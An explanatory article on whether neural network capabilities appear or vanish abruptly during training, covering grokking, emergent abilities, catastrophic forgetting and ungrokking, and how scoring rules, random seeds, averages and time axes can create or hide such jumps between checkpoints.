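# Do AI capabilities appear and vanish abruptly during training, and can testing at checkpoints catch it?

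## Background: training runs, checkpoints and capabilities

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, and the network's average error usually falls smoothly. But some abilities appear or disappear within a short stretch of training, and some lost abilities return after very little further training.

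The usual way to find out what a model can do before its training ends is to test saved copies at intervals. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, that if a capability can appear with a small amount of extra training, tests on intermediate copies offer "limited assurance about the final model".

### Training, one step at a time

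Someone who learns a poem by heart reads a line, tries to continue from memory, checks the page and tries again. Language models learn in a loop of roughly that shape. The training program takes a batch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then computes the loss, a number that is high when the network gave the true next token a low probability. The usual formula is −ln(p), where p is the probability of the true token: a p of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, a p of 0.5 gives 0.69, and certainty gives zero. For each weight the program works out the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew, and moves the weight a little the other way:

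new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets how far each weight moves. Practical methods rescale the gradient in various ways but keep this basic form of update. Each update is called a step, and a training run is the whole series of steps from the initial weights to the final ones. Researchers measure a run's length in steps, tokens processed, or FLOPs, the arithmetic operations the computers carried out.

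A low loss on the training data shows only that the network fits that data. That is enough if the goal is to memorise a poem, but not if it is to learn arithmetic, so researchers hold back some examples as test data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) did this in *Grokking* with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. One of their tasks was division in a number system that wraps round at 97, as a clock wraps round at 12. They trained the networks on half of the division table and tested them on the other half. A network that had only memorised the first half would do no better than chance on the second.

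Large language models are trained in several stages. In pretraining, by far the longest, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues this on a smaller, selected set of text, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces whole answers, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and the training program makes highly graded answers more likely. Each new stage trains the model to do something different, and may no longer include the examples that kept an earlier ability in practice.

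A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Each training step overwrites the previous weights, so a developer needs a checkpoint to test an earlier version of the model or restart training from it under different conditions. Researchers often study Pythia, a public family of language models, because it comes with its intermediate checkpoints and training text. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, surveys research on such series of checkpoints and compares it to embryology, and the study of finished models to anatomy.

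A result from one checkpoint may not hold at another. Barez and colleagues point out that the parts of a network that carry out an algorithm can change while the algorithm persists, so even a correct account of how a model works may be out of date thousands of training steps later. They raise the same problem for models that keep learning after release, because their test results describe an earlier version than the one in use.

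### Three meanings of "the model can do it"

In *Memory* (1885), Hermann Ebbinghaus describes a person who learns a poem, doesn't look at it for half a year, and can then recall only fragments. Whether this person still knows the poem depends on the test. They can't recite it on request, but they might manage if somebody supplied the opening line. Even if that fails, they may relearn it in far less time than somebody new to it would need. Similarly, a network may show a capability on request, show it only when given a hint, or show traces of it only by relearning it quickly.

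A score is the result of one test, in one wording, at one moment. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested how much the wording matters by giving language models several paraphrases of each question. It measured the share of questions a model got right in at least one version and the share it got right in every version. The first share was well above accuracy on the original wording, and a model that failed the original often answered a paraphrase correctly. The study interprets this as a sign that models have knowledge they do not reliably retrieve. Some of these correct answers could be luck, since five independent random guesses on a four-option question include at least one right answer 76% of the time. Guessing is much less likely to produce a right answer to every version, but the stricter measure misses real abilities that a model shows only on some wordings.

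A capability is what a model can do under good conditions, such as a well-chosen prompt, room to write out intermediate steps, and possibly a little extra training. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition from philosophy: a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A failure therefore doesn't by itself show that the system lacks the capability. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Models did badly on some of its tasks until researchers prompted them to reason step by step, and then did much better with no change to their weights.

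Reliable success on a task shows that a model has the capability, but failure shows only that the conditions tested were not enough, because nobody can list every condition under which the model might succeed.

Extra training may draw out an ability that was already there or teach it from nothing. To separate the two, Ebbinghaus compared the time needed to relearn the old poem with the time needed to learn a similar poem of the same length, and counted only the difference as memory. For a network, the equivalent control would be to give the same extra training to a comparable model that never had the ability.

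That comparison leads to the knowledge stored in the weights, which may survive when no prompt can bring it out. Ebbinghaus measured what was left of a memory by the work it saved:

savings = (first learning effort − relearning effort) / first learning effort

Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, give the example of a list that took 25 repetitions to learn and 20 to relearn, which is a savings of 5/25, or 20%. Savings of zero mean that the earlier learning didn't help, and 100% means that nothing was lost. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, prove mathematically that the measure does not depend on how strongly the learner first took in the material, so in principle it allows a fair comparison between things learned well and things learned badly. But psychologists found it less reliable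 than other measures and largely dropped it, until a later version that stops at partial mastery, such as half the items correct, brought it back into some use.

Researchers can also look inside a network. Park and colleagues trained an image generator on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked it for small blue ones, which were not in the training data. During training, the researchers could get small blue circles by directly manipulating the network's internal representations well before the ordinary instruction produced them. They call this a hidden capability. The experiment used tiny pictures and few concepts, and the researchers hypothesize that the finding extends to large generative models.

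Researchers more often use a probe, which takes less compute. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from a network's internal activity. Kendiukhov lists two well-known problems with probes. The network may not use the information a probe finds, and a powerful probe may compute the result itself, leading researchers to attribute it to the network.

Scores can also make a model look more capable than it is. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Forgetting Is Everywhere* that forgetting differs from declining performance, because a learner can lose relevant knowledge with no immediate change in its results. For example, a pupil who has forgotten the last verse of a poem will still get full marks if the teacher only asks for the first.

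### What counts as abrupt

A change is abrupt if it takes up a small part of the training run, on a stated measure and time axis. That part can be calculated as the length of the shortest stretch of training that contains most of the change (say 80%), divided by the length of the run. If accuracy rises from 10% to 90% over a run of 100,000 steps, and 64 of those 80 percentage points arrive within 2,000 steps, the change occupies 2% of the run. Both the 80% threshold and the cutoff for a "small" part are conventions, so the calculated share is more informative than the word "abrupt".

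A statement about when a capability appears has to include how it was measured. Ebbinghaus describes recitation as fragmentary and halting at first, then more certain, and finally free of error. Someone who counts correct lines will record progress over the whole evening, but someone who counts only perfect recitations will record nothing until the reading after which the first one occurs.

The time axis also affects how abrupt a change looks. In the best-known run of Power and colleagues, accuracy on the training half of the table was close to perfect before step 1,000. Accuracy on the withheld half improved very little until about step 100,000 and approached perfection only near step 1,000,000. The period from 100,000 to 1,000,000 takes up the last sixth of a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase has the same width, but 90% of a linear one. The rise may have filled only part of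 that period, so these figures show that it came late but not that it was quick.

How abrupt a change looks also depends on the length of the run. Barez and colleagues cite work in which induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. That window is 25% of a 10-billion-token run, but would be only 0.025% of a 10-trillion-token run if the timing stayed the same. For a developer deciding how often to test, the number of tokens a change takes is therefore as important as its share of the run.

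All of this concerns a single network as it trains, but much of the literature on sudden abilities compares finished models of different sizes. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and each point on their graphs is a separate model. For instance, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems, and performance jumped at 13 billion.

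Testing one model repeatedly during training differs from testing many models of different sizes once each. A jump in ability between two models does not show that the larger one acquired the ability suddenly, since it may have developed over most of that model's training. The models compared can also be far apart in size. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, Google's PaLM model improved markedly between versions with 62 billion and 540 billion weights, a roughly tenfold difference in training compute, and the graph has no data for the sizes in between.

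### Four lines of research

Grokking is a jump in a network's accuracy on unseen examples long after it has learned its training examples. Power and colleagues, who coined the name, saw it in many tasks when the training set was barely large enough for their networks to find the rule.

Emergence became its own research topic when Wei and colleagues collected dozens of abilities that only larger models had shown. Other researchers also use the word for an ability that appears partway through a single training run, so a claim about emergence means little unless it is clear whether the comparison is between models of different sizes or between points in one run.

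Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. Work on it goes back to an experiment by McCloskey and Cohen (1989), which *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes. A network first learned 17 sums that involve adding one, then began training on 17 that involve adding two. Within five learning trials on the new sums, its accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20%, and by the fifteenth trial it got none of them right.

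Relearning means regaining a lost capability through further training, often much faster than the first time. The study of relearning began with Ebbinghaus, who measured "savings", the reduction in effort needed to learn something again. French credits Hetherington and Seidenberg with applying this measure to neural networks. They found that a network that seemed to have forgotten everything it had learned could often relearn it very quickly.

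### Between two tests

If a model fails a test at one checkpoint and passes it at the next, it gained the capability somewhere between them, but the results don't show whether the change was gradual or abrupt. A model that passes at both checkpoints may have lost the capability and regained it in between. One that fails at both may have gained the capability and lost it again, or may still have it but need a hint in the prompt to show it.

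A developer who tests checkpoints at steps 10,000 and 20,000 measures the model's abilities only at those two points. The tests also cover only some of those abilities, which may number in the thousands. How much can a network gain, lose or recover in the 10,000 steps between, and which of those changes would be detectable in either checkpoint?

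## How the choice of measure creates or hides a jump

Suppose a model scores 4% at one checkpoint and 74% at the next. The model may have changed a great deal, or it may have changed only a little and the scoring rule turned that into a large change in score. Researchers have debated this mostly by comparing models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to one model at two points in training.

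### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues themselves warned that exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right, could make many small improvements look like one jump. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the models' loss on the correct answer improved even among small models whose scores were near chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because they also saw jumps on classification tasks, where small errors can't add up over a long answer.

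Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made the scoring rule the main explanation. Their argument starts from the observation that loss falls smoothly as models grow. Since loss is −ln(p), the probability p of getting a token right must then rise smoothly as well. If an answer has L tokens and errors on them are independent, then approximately:

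chance of a fully correct answer = p^L

expected number of wrong tokens = L × (1 − p)

As the error rate per token falls, the number of wrong tokens falls in proportion, while the chance of a perfect answer stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Errors in real answers are not independent, as noted in the paper, so the formulas give only the general shape of these curves.

To test this, Schaeffer and colleagues had four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion weights, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance on the longer answers jumped at the largest size. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer. On this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. Even the small models were above chance on exact match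 when given enough test questions to detect their rare successes.

The paper also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities identified by hand on BIG-Bench appeared under two of its 39 preferred metrics, exact match and multiple choice grade. Multiple choice grade gives full marks if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and nothing otherwise. When the researchers replaced it with the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer, the jumps disappeared for LaMDA, a family of Google models. They also created a jump on purpose. Networks that read handwritten digits improve gradually with size, but they seem to acquire the ability suddenly if they get credit only for classifying several digits in a row correctly.

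This is good evidence that many published jumps came from the scoring. It doesn't show that all did, since the re-scoring covered two arithmetic tasks and a selection of LaMDA's results. Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't rule out emergent abilities in large language models.

### A thirty-token answer

The formulas work in both directions. Suppose an answer needs 30 correct tokens:

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Fully correct answers |
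|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 15 | about one in a billion |
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.97 | 0.9 | 40% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

A model seems to gain an ability when its per-token accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.99, and to lose it if accuracy falls back to 0.90. Either change amounts to fewer than three tokens per answer. A fall from 0.80 to 0.50 is much larger, but it would barely change the exact-match score, which was already close to zero.

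The effect on apparent speed is just as large. If accuracy per token rises at a constant rate from 0 to 1 over a training run, 80% of the gain in exact match arrives in the last 5% of the run. If accuracy per token then declines at the same rate, 80% of the exact-match score is gone within the first 5% of the decline. A developer who sees an exact-match score collapse between two checkpoints therefore can't tell from that score alone how much ability the model has lost.

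Multiple-choice tests distort results in a different way, by applying a threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden score rises smoothly but the test records only whether it has passed the threshold. On a four-option question, the right option's probability might rise from 0.24 to 0.27 and overtake its closest rival, which changes the mark from zero to full. The score on a single question always changes in a jump like this, but the score on a thousand-question test jumps only if many questions cross the threshold at about the same time.

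### Jumps that survive a change of measure

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and tested them about every 43 billion tokens on twelve sets of tasks. The models improved from the start on eight of these. On the other four, which were exam questions and math word problems in English and Chinese, all three models stayed at chance until their training loss fell to about 2.2, then improved.

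Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with continuous measures for the two sets of exam questions. The probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, which seems to support Schaeffer and colleagues. But Du and colleagues point out that this early improvement only brought the models to the level of one that knows nothing and gives each of four options a probability of 25%, which scores 0.75. A model that knows nothing but guesses confidently does worse. Du and colleagues conclude that the threshold is real. However, performance climbed gradually once the models had passed it, so the improvement started late but wasn't sudden.

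A jump can appear even without an all-or-nothing scoring rule. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Pythia models an incomplete sequence and tracked the probability of the correct next token. It stayed very small and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. For most of the run, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or 0.7% of the 143,000 total steps.

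A continuous measure can still exaggerate a change. If the loss on a token falls at a constant rate from 7 to 0, the token's probability is only 5% when the loss reaches 3, and it rises the other 95 percentage points in the last three-sevenths of the time. Plotting the loss as well as the probability is therefore worthwhile. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others.

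*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) replies that people often care about the nonlinear measure itself. For example, one wrong token can stop a program from running, which makes it useless even if the rest is correct. The paper also suggests that smooth measures may be a product of hindsight, because researchers tend to find them only after seeing the jump. Similarly, Wei and colleagues could not use the steady improvement in loss to predict the model size at which scores would rise sharply. A smooth underlying curve helps a developer predict when a model will become useful or dangerous only if someone has worked out in advance where on that curve the threshold lies.

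### Smooth averages of sudden changes

A measure can also hide sudden changes behind a smooth curve. Average loss combines everything a model is learning, so many small jumps at different times can add up to a smooth decline.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory. They assume that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills or facts, which they call quanta, and that the network has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't. Some quanta are useful far more often than others. If we rank them by how often they are needed, the share of examples that need quantum number k is

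p(k) ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. An example has a high loss b before the network learns the relevant quantum and a low loss a afterwards. If the network learns the quanta in order of usefulness and has learned the first n, then

average loss = a + (b − a) × share of examples that need a quantum beyond the first n

That share shrinks roughly in proportion to n^−α. The average loss therefore follows a smooth power law, as researchers observe in practice, even though each quantum arrives all at once.

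The researchers built a task on which the assumptions hold. It had 500 subtasks. In each, the network received 100 random bits and had to say whether three particular bits, different for each subtask, contained an even or odd number of ones. Knowing two of the three bits is no help, since the third decides the answer. They set α to 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the overall loss declined smoothly. The drop on the hundredth subtask, for example, would go unnoticed in the average because that subtask makes up only about one example in 1,800. If learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, as the theory assumes, it also takes about 630 times as long to learn as the first.

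Whether language models learn this way is less certain. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of several sizes on individual tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but on most it fell at several. This fits the theory if most tokens depend on many quanta. The researchers concede that a smooth learning process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, because they had only one model of each size. They also treat the quanta as independent, while *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence from checkpoints that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the discrete skills but reports that the original theory usually underestimates how steeply loss falls with more training steps. So the theory shows that a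 smooth loss curve is compatible with many jumps, but to find out whether there are any, one has to examine the individual losses that make up the average.

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) studied a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. They recorded its loss on each of 5,000 output digits every 20 training steps and grouped digits whose loss fell in a similar pattern. The groups separated digits by place value, but they didn't reveal when the network learned to carry a one. In the group that best captured carrying, only 51% of the digits involved a carry.

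They then split each change in loss further. A training step moves the weights in many directions at once, and one can estimate how much of the change in loss comes from movement along each direction:

contribution of a direction ≈ slope of the loss in that direction × distance moved in that direction

The full method adds a correction for the curvature of the loss. When Kangaslahti and colleagues grouped the digits by these contributions, carries made up 97% of the best group, though that was the most favourable of many. About a third of all groups showed a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off. When they grouped the digits by the undivided loss, they found no such late breakthroughs. The method needs closely spaced checkpoints and a lot of computation, so they have only tried it on small models. The results do show that a model can gain a skill without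 any sign of it in the average loss or the loss on individual answers.

An average can also hide a loss of ability. In the 500-subtask example, if a network completely forgot the hundredth subtask, its average accuracy would fall by less than 0.03 percentage points, partly because it would still get half of that subtask's answers right by guessing.

### What random seeds do

A random seed is the number that determines a network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. Most comparisons between model sizes use one seed per size, so they can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed.

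Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful networks and the average accuracy grew gradually, but the most common result jumped from low to high when successes began to outnumber failures. In a related counting task, accuracy rose steadily with size for one seed and leapt for another, though the training data and settings were the same.

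Size still mattered, since no single-layer network could handle the longer numbers and successful networks appeared suddenly at three layers. But most networks succeeded only at sizes well above this minimum, so a researcher who trained only one network of each size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters of networks when they replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so the scoring rule had not created the clusters. They also found two groups with Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. They took a trained model with 500 million weights, randomly reset part of it in 80 different ways, and trained each version further on news text with 10% multiple-choice exam questions mixed in. Some versions scored close to 0% on the exam because they didn't answer in the required format,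 while the others reached at least 25%, the level of random guessing. All 80 versions of a model three times as large reached about that level or better. Much of the split was therefore due to whether a version used the required format, not how well it knew the subject. Training many large models from scratch would have been too expensive, so it is still unknown how much the largest models vary between seeds.

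Averaging over seeds can hide sudden jumps within runs and large differences between them. Suppose ten runs each go from 0% to 100% in a single step, but at different times. Their average climbs gradually. Now suppose every model scores either 0% or 100%, and two of ten small models, five of ten medium ones and eight of ten large ones succeed. The average rises from 20% to 50% to 80%, which looks like steady improvement. Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to turn statements into questions, and an average of 70% could describe either of the two patterns they found. The three-layer networks all scored around 70%, while the six-layer networks mostly scored 100%, with a few at 0%.

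Chance also affects which curves get published. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, and Schaeffer and colleagues count about 40 metrics per task and 10 model families. That makes about 88,000 possible curves, and anyone who searches them for jumps will probably find a few that arose by chance.

### The time axis

Plotting training steps on a logarithmic axis makes late changes look more sudden than they are and early changes look more gradual. In a run of ten million steps plotted from step 1, a change that lasts from step five million to step ten million takes up half the run but only 4% of the graph's width, so it looks abrupt. A change between steps 10 and 100 takes up 14% of the width and looks gradual, though it lasts for only about 0.001% of the run.

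How abrupt a loss of ability looks also depends on where the step count begins. Suppose a model trains for a million steps, then switches to new data and loses an old skill within 100 steps. On a logarithmic axis, the loss looks like a vertical line if steps are counted from the start of training, but like a gradual decline across two tenfold intervals if they are counted from the switch. Both graphs are accurate, but neither is much use unless the report also gives the number of steps the loss took.

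Wide gaps between checkpoints make results harder to interpret on any axis, as do wide gaps between model sizes. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) found several improvements that seemed to happen simultaneously as a language model acquired grammar, but notes that they occurred late in training, when checkpoints were sparser. The improvements may have happened one after another.

A linear axis avoids the distortion of a logarithmic one, but people can still disagree about what counts as sudden. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a tiny model on Shakespeare and reported a transition visible on a linear axis. The model's vocabulary of correct words grew sharply between steps 250 and 400 of 600. This growth took a quarter of the run, which most people would call fast but hardly abrupt.

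### Judging a claim of abruptness

*From Approximation to Emergence* considers a claim of emergence stronger if it holds up under different metrics, subsets of the data and prompts, and if there is evidence of a mechanism behind it. The first three checks apply equally to a claim of sudden loss, or to a claim that nothing sudden happened. Together with the effects of seeds and axes, they suggest the following list:

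- Score the same outputs again with partial credit, and look at the loss on the correct answers. If the jump disappears, the underlying skill changed gradually, though its usefulness may still have changed suddenly.
- Check whether the score was near its floor or ceiling. A model at 0% on exact match can get much worse, or much better, without any change in its score.
- Break the average down by skill and by difficulty. A smooth total can hide jumps, and a mixture of easy and hard questions can create an apparent threshold.
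- Try other prompts, in case the model gained or lost only the answer format.
- Plot each seed separately. If there is only one, the timing of the change may be specific to that run.
- Redraw the graph on a linear axis, and give the number of steps or tokens between the last measurement before the change and the first one after it. The change can't be located more precisely than that.

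## Grokking and two ways of losing it again

Grokking is the best understood of the sudden gains because it happens in networks small enough for researchers to work out the learned algorithm from the weights. The usual task, modular addition, also avoids some measurement problems. Each answer is a single token, so small errors can't add up over a long answer, and researchers can test a network on every possible question. A network that has grokked can lose the ability again if it continues training on fewer examples, or on the same examples for long enough.

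### Adding on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, with totals wrapping round to 0 at 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network had a single layer with 4 attention heads and 512 neurons. Training lasted 40,000 steps, each using the whole training set.

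Accuracy on the training questions quickly reached 100%, but accuracy on the test questions stayed low until around step 10,000, then rose to nearly 100%. This happened with all five random seeds. Test loss also dropped suddenly, so the jump in accuracy doesn't come from marking each answer as either right or wrong.

An important ingredient is weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

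new weight = old weight − learning rate × (gradient + λ × old weight)

Nanda and colleagues set λ to 1 and the learning rate to 0.001, so each step took 0.1% off every weight. Without gradient updates, a weight would halve in about 700 steps. Their networks didn't grok without weight decay or some similar constraint. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) reports that, across four kinds of task, all 24 runs with weight decay grokked and none of the 24 without it did. In *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), the delay before grokking was almost inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay, so halving the weight decay roughly doubled the delay.

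By examining the weights and activity of the trained network, Nanda and colleagues worked out what it had learned: it adds numbers by rotation.

Picture a clock face with 113 marks. To add 100 and 20, turn the hand by 100 marks and then by another 20, and it ends up on mark 7. The network has several such clocks, and on clock k each unit turns the hand by k marks instead of one. It stores every number as the sine and cosine of its angle, then combines the two numbers with a formula from school trigonometry:

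cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

To score a possible answer c, the network turns the hand back by c and measures how close it is to its starting point. The scores from all the clocks add up:

score of c = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

For the right answer, every cosine is 1. The network used five clocks, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It needs more than one because on a single clock, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. For 100 + 20 on the k = 14 clock, the right answer scores 1 and the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998. With all five clocks counted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the same wrong answer scores only 1.4.

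The network's loss rose considerably when the researchers removed any one of the five clocks from its output. The loss fell by 70% when they kept only the clocks, so the rest of the output did nothing useful. Other networks may organise the calculation differently. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) found periodic outputs in a transformer with only about 12,000 weights, but no neat circle in the way it stored the digits.

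### Before the jump

Nanda and colleagues then used the finished algorithm to examine earlier points in training. They computed the loss with only the five clocks kept in the output, to see how well the algorithm worked on its own. They also computed the loss on the training questions with the clocks removed, to see how well the network could do from memory.

In the first 1,400 steps, the network memorised the training questions and did not use the clocks. From step 1,400 to step 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but the clocks steadily improved and the network relied less on memory. Test performance jumped only between steps 9,400 and 14,000, a span covering 11.5% of the run, when weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with answers to new questions.

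*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes a three-stage process in which weight decay prunes the frequencies the algorithm doesn't use. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the rule is present before the network generalises. The researchers trained simple networks on data with so many wrong labels that the networks got only 0.40% of answers right. They then extracted angles from the weights and used them to build an idealised network, which got 95.8% right. The method also gave substantial accuracy at checkpoints where an ordinary network had fitted its training data but not yet generalised. Some of this success comes from the form of the idealised network, which the researchers supplied.

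When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough training data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both losses still fell sharply some way into training. Scarce data explains the long delay between memorising and generalising, but a network can improve suddenly even with plenty of data.

### Two circuits in competition

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer a reason why weight decay removes the memorised answers and keeps the rule. They use the word "circuit" for an internal mechanism that produces answers, and suppose that a grokking network contains one that memorises and one that generalises. Their argument has four steps:

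1. A network gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit. Once it gets every training question right, it can reduce its loss further only by raising the right answers' logits above the others, which usually takes larger weights.
2. Weight decay pushes the weights down. Training therefore balances two terms: total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × sum of squared weights, where α sets the strength of weight decay.
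3. Both circuits raise the right logits on training questions. If the generalising circuit achieves the same logits with smaller weights, the network can reduce its total loss by strengthening that circuit and weakening the other. Varma and colleagues call such a circuit more efficient.
4. The memorising circuit forms faster, so the network relies on it first and switches later.

A simulation tested this reasoning with two fixed lookup tables, one for each circuit, and training adjusted only their strengths. Test loss fell after a delay when the generalising table was more efficient but slower to learn. It never fell when that table was less efficient, and it fell without a delay when both tables were equally fast to learn.

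Memorising becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, because each new example must be memorised too, whereas a rule that already gives the right answer needs no change. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each memorised example adds 1 to the sum of squared weights, and that the rule adds 1,000 however many examples there are. Memorising gives the smaller sum with 400 examples, and the rule does with 3,000. The sums are equal at 1,000 examples, which is the critical dataset size in this illustration. Doubling α doubles the penalty on both, so the critical size stays the same.

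To measure how large the weights must be for memorising and for generalising, the researchers trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on datasets large enough for the rule to replace memorisation. As the dataset grew, memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, while generalising networks didn't. The results varied a lot between seeds, perhaps because different sets of clocks need weights of different sizes.

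Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is incomplete, because other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar, weaker effect. Too much weight decay can also prevent grokking. In Ootani's experiments, the share of runs that grokked rose from 20% to 90% as weight decay increased, then fell to zero as it increased further.

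### Taking examples away

If training favours the more efficient circuit, shrinking the dataset should undo grokking. Below the critical size, memorising the remaining training examples is more efficient than applying the rule. Further training should then strengthen the memorising circuit and weaken the one that applies the rule, so accuracy on other questions should fall. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They regard it as a special case of catastrophic forgetting, though the researchers only remove training examples and add nothing new to learn.

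They trained networks on all 12,769 addition questions, then continued training on subsets of 390 to 1,494 questions, using ten seeds for each of seven subset sizes. Accuracy on the questions kept in training stayed at 100%. Accuracy on the questions left out fell to a low level when the subset was small enough, even though the networks had earlier trained on them and answered them correctly. At intermediate subset sizes, it settled between that level and 100%.

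In a further test, final accuracy varied with dataset size in almost the same way at each strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts. Ungrokking also occurred in many other arithmetic and symmetry tasks, and in most of them the dataset size at which accuracy fell did not depend on weight decay.

The critical size depended on whether the network had already grokked. A network that started from random weights reached a test accuracy of about 0.7 with some 2,000 examples, while networks that had already grokked settled at about the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. A grokked network can therefore keep much of its ability on a dataset too small for most new networks to acquire it. This dependence on history is called hysteresis.

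Part of this difference may come from unfinished training. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from random weights on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, and at least six clearly ended with middling accuracy, which they call semi-grokking. Others stayed at that level for millions of steps before generalising fully. One network with 1,532 examples reached an accuracy of about 0.55 at step 8 million, stayed there for 10 million steps, then rose to 1. The researchers guess that many of the networks that ended with middling accuracy would also have improved with more training. Networks started from random weights also reached a higher training loss than networks started from a grokked solution, so they had not found the best solution available.

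Final accuracy after ungrokking varied smoothly with dataset size. Each reduction in data lowered accuracy somewhat, although the change looks abrupt on a graph that covers a wide range of sizes. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds. The theory still explains the direction of the change, but it doesn't give a single dataset size above which the network is sure to keep the ability.

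Ootani's results also suggest a range rather than a single boundary. On a task that combined two products, 4 of 10 networks grokked with 2,000 examples and all 10 did with 3,000. Changing the number of processor threads, which slightly alters rounding by changing the order of additions, switched 49 of 300 runs between success and failure without a detectable change in the overall success rate.

### Training for too long

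Ungrokking requires a smaller dataset. Prakash and Martin (2026) found in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* that accuracy can also fall when the data stay the same. They call this anti-grokking.

Their main network had three layers and learned to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. It trained on 1,000 images, 100 for each digit, without weight decay, and its initial weights were eight times the usual size. Training accuracy levelled off between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Test accuracy rose quickly after about step 100,000, peaked near step 1,000,000, and had fallen to about 0.5 by step 10,000,000, while training accuracy remained perfect.

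Prakash and Martin write in their abstract that test accuracy "collapses back to chance", but their own measurements show a smaller fall. Guessing would give 10% on ten digits and about 0.9% on addition with 113 possible answers. They report these accuracies for a second digit experiment, with smaller initial weights, and for a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition:

| Experiment | Before grokking | During grokking | After the fall |
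|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, smaller initial weights | 49% | 89% | 62% |
| Modular addition, averages | 40% | 97% | 68% |
| Modular addition, detailed analysis | 13% | 100% | 60% |

The networks lost roughly half to two-thirds of what they had gained through grokking, and remained far better than chance.

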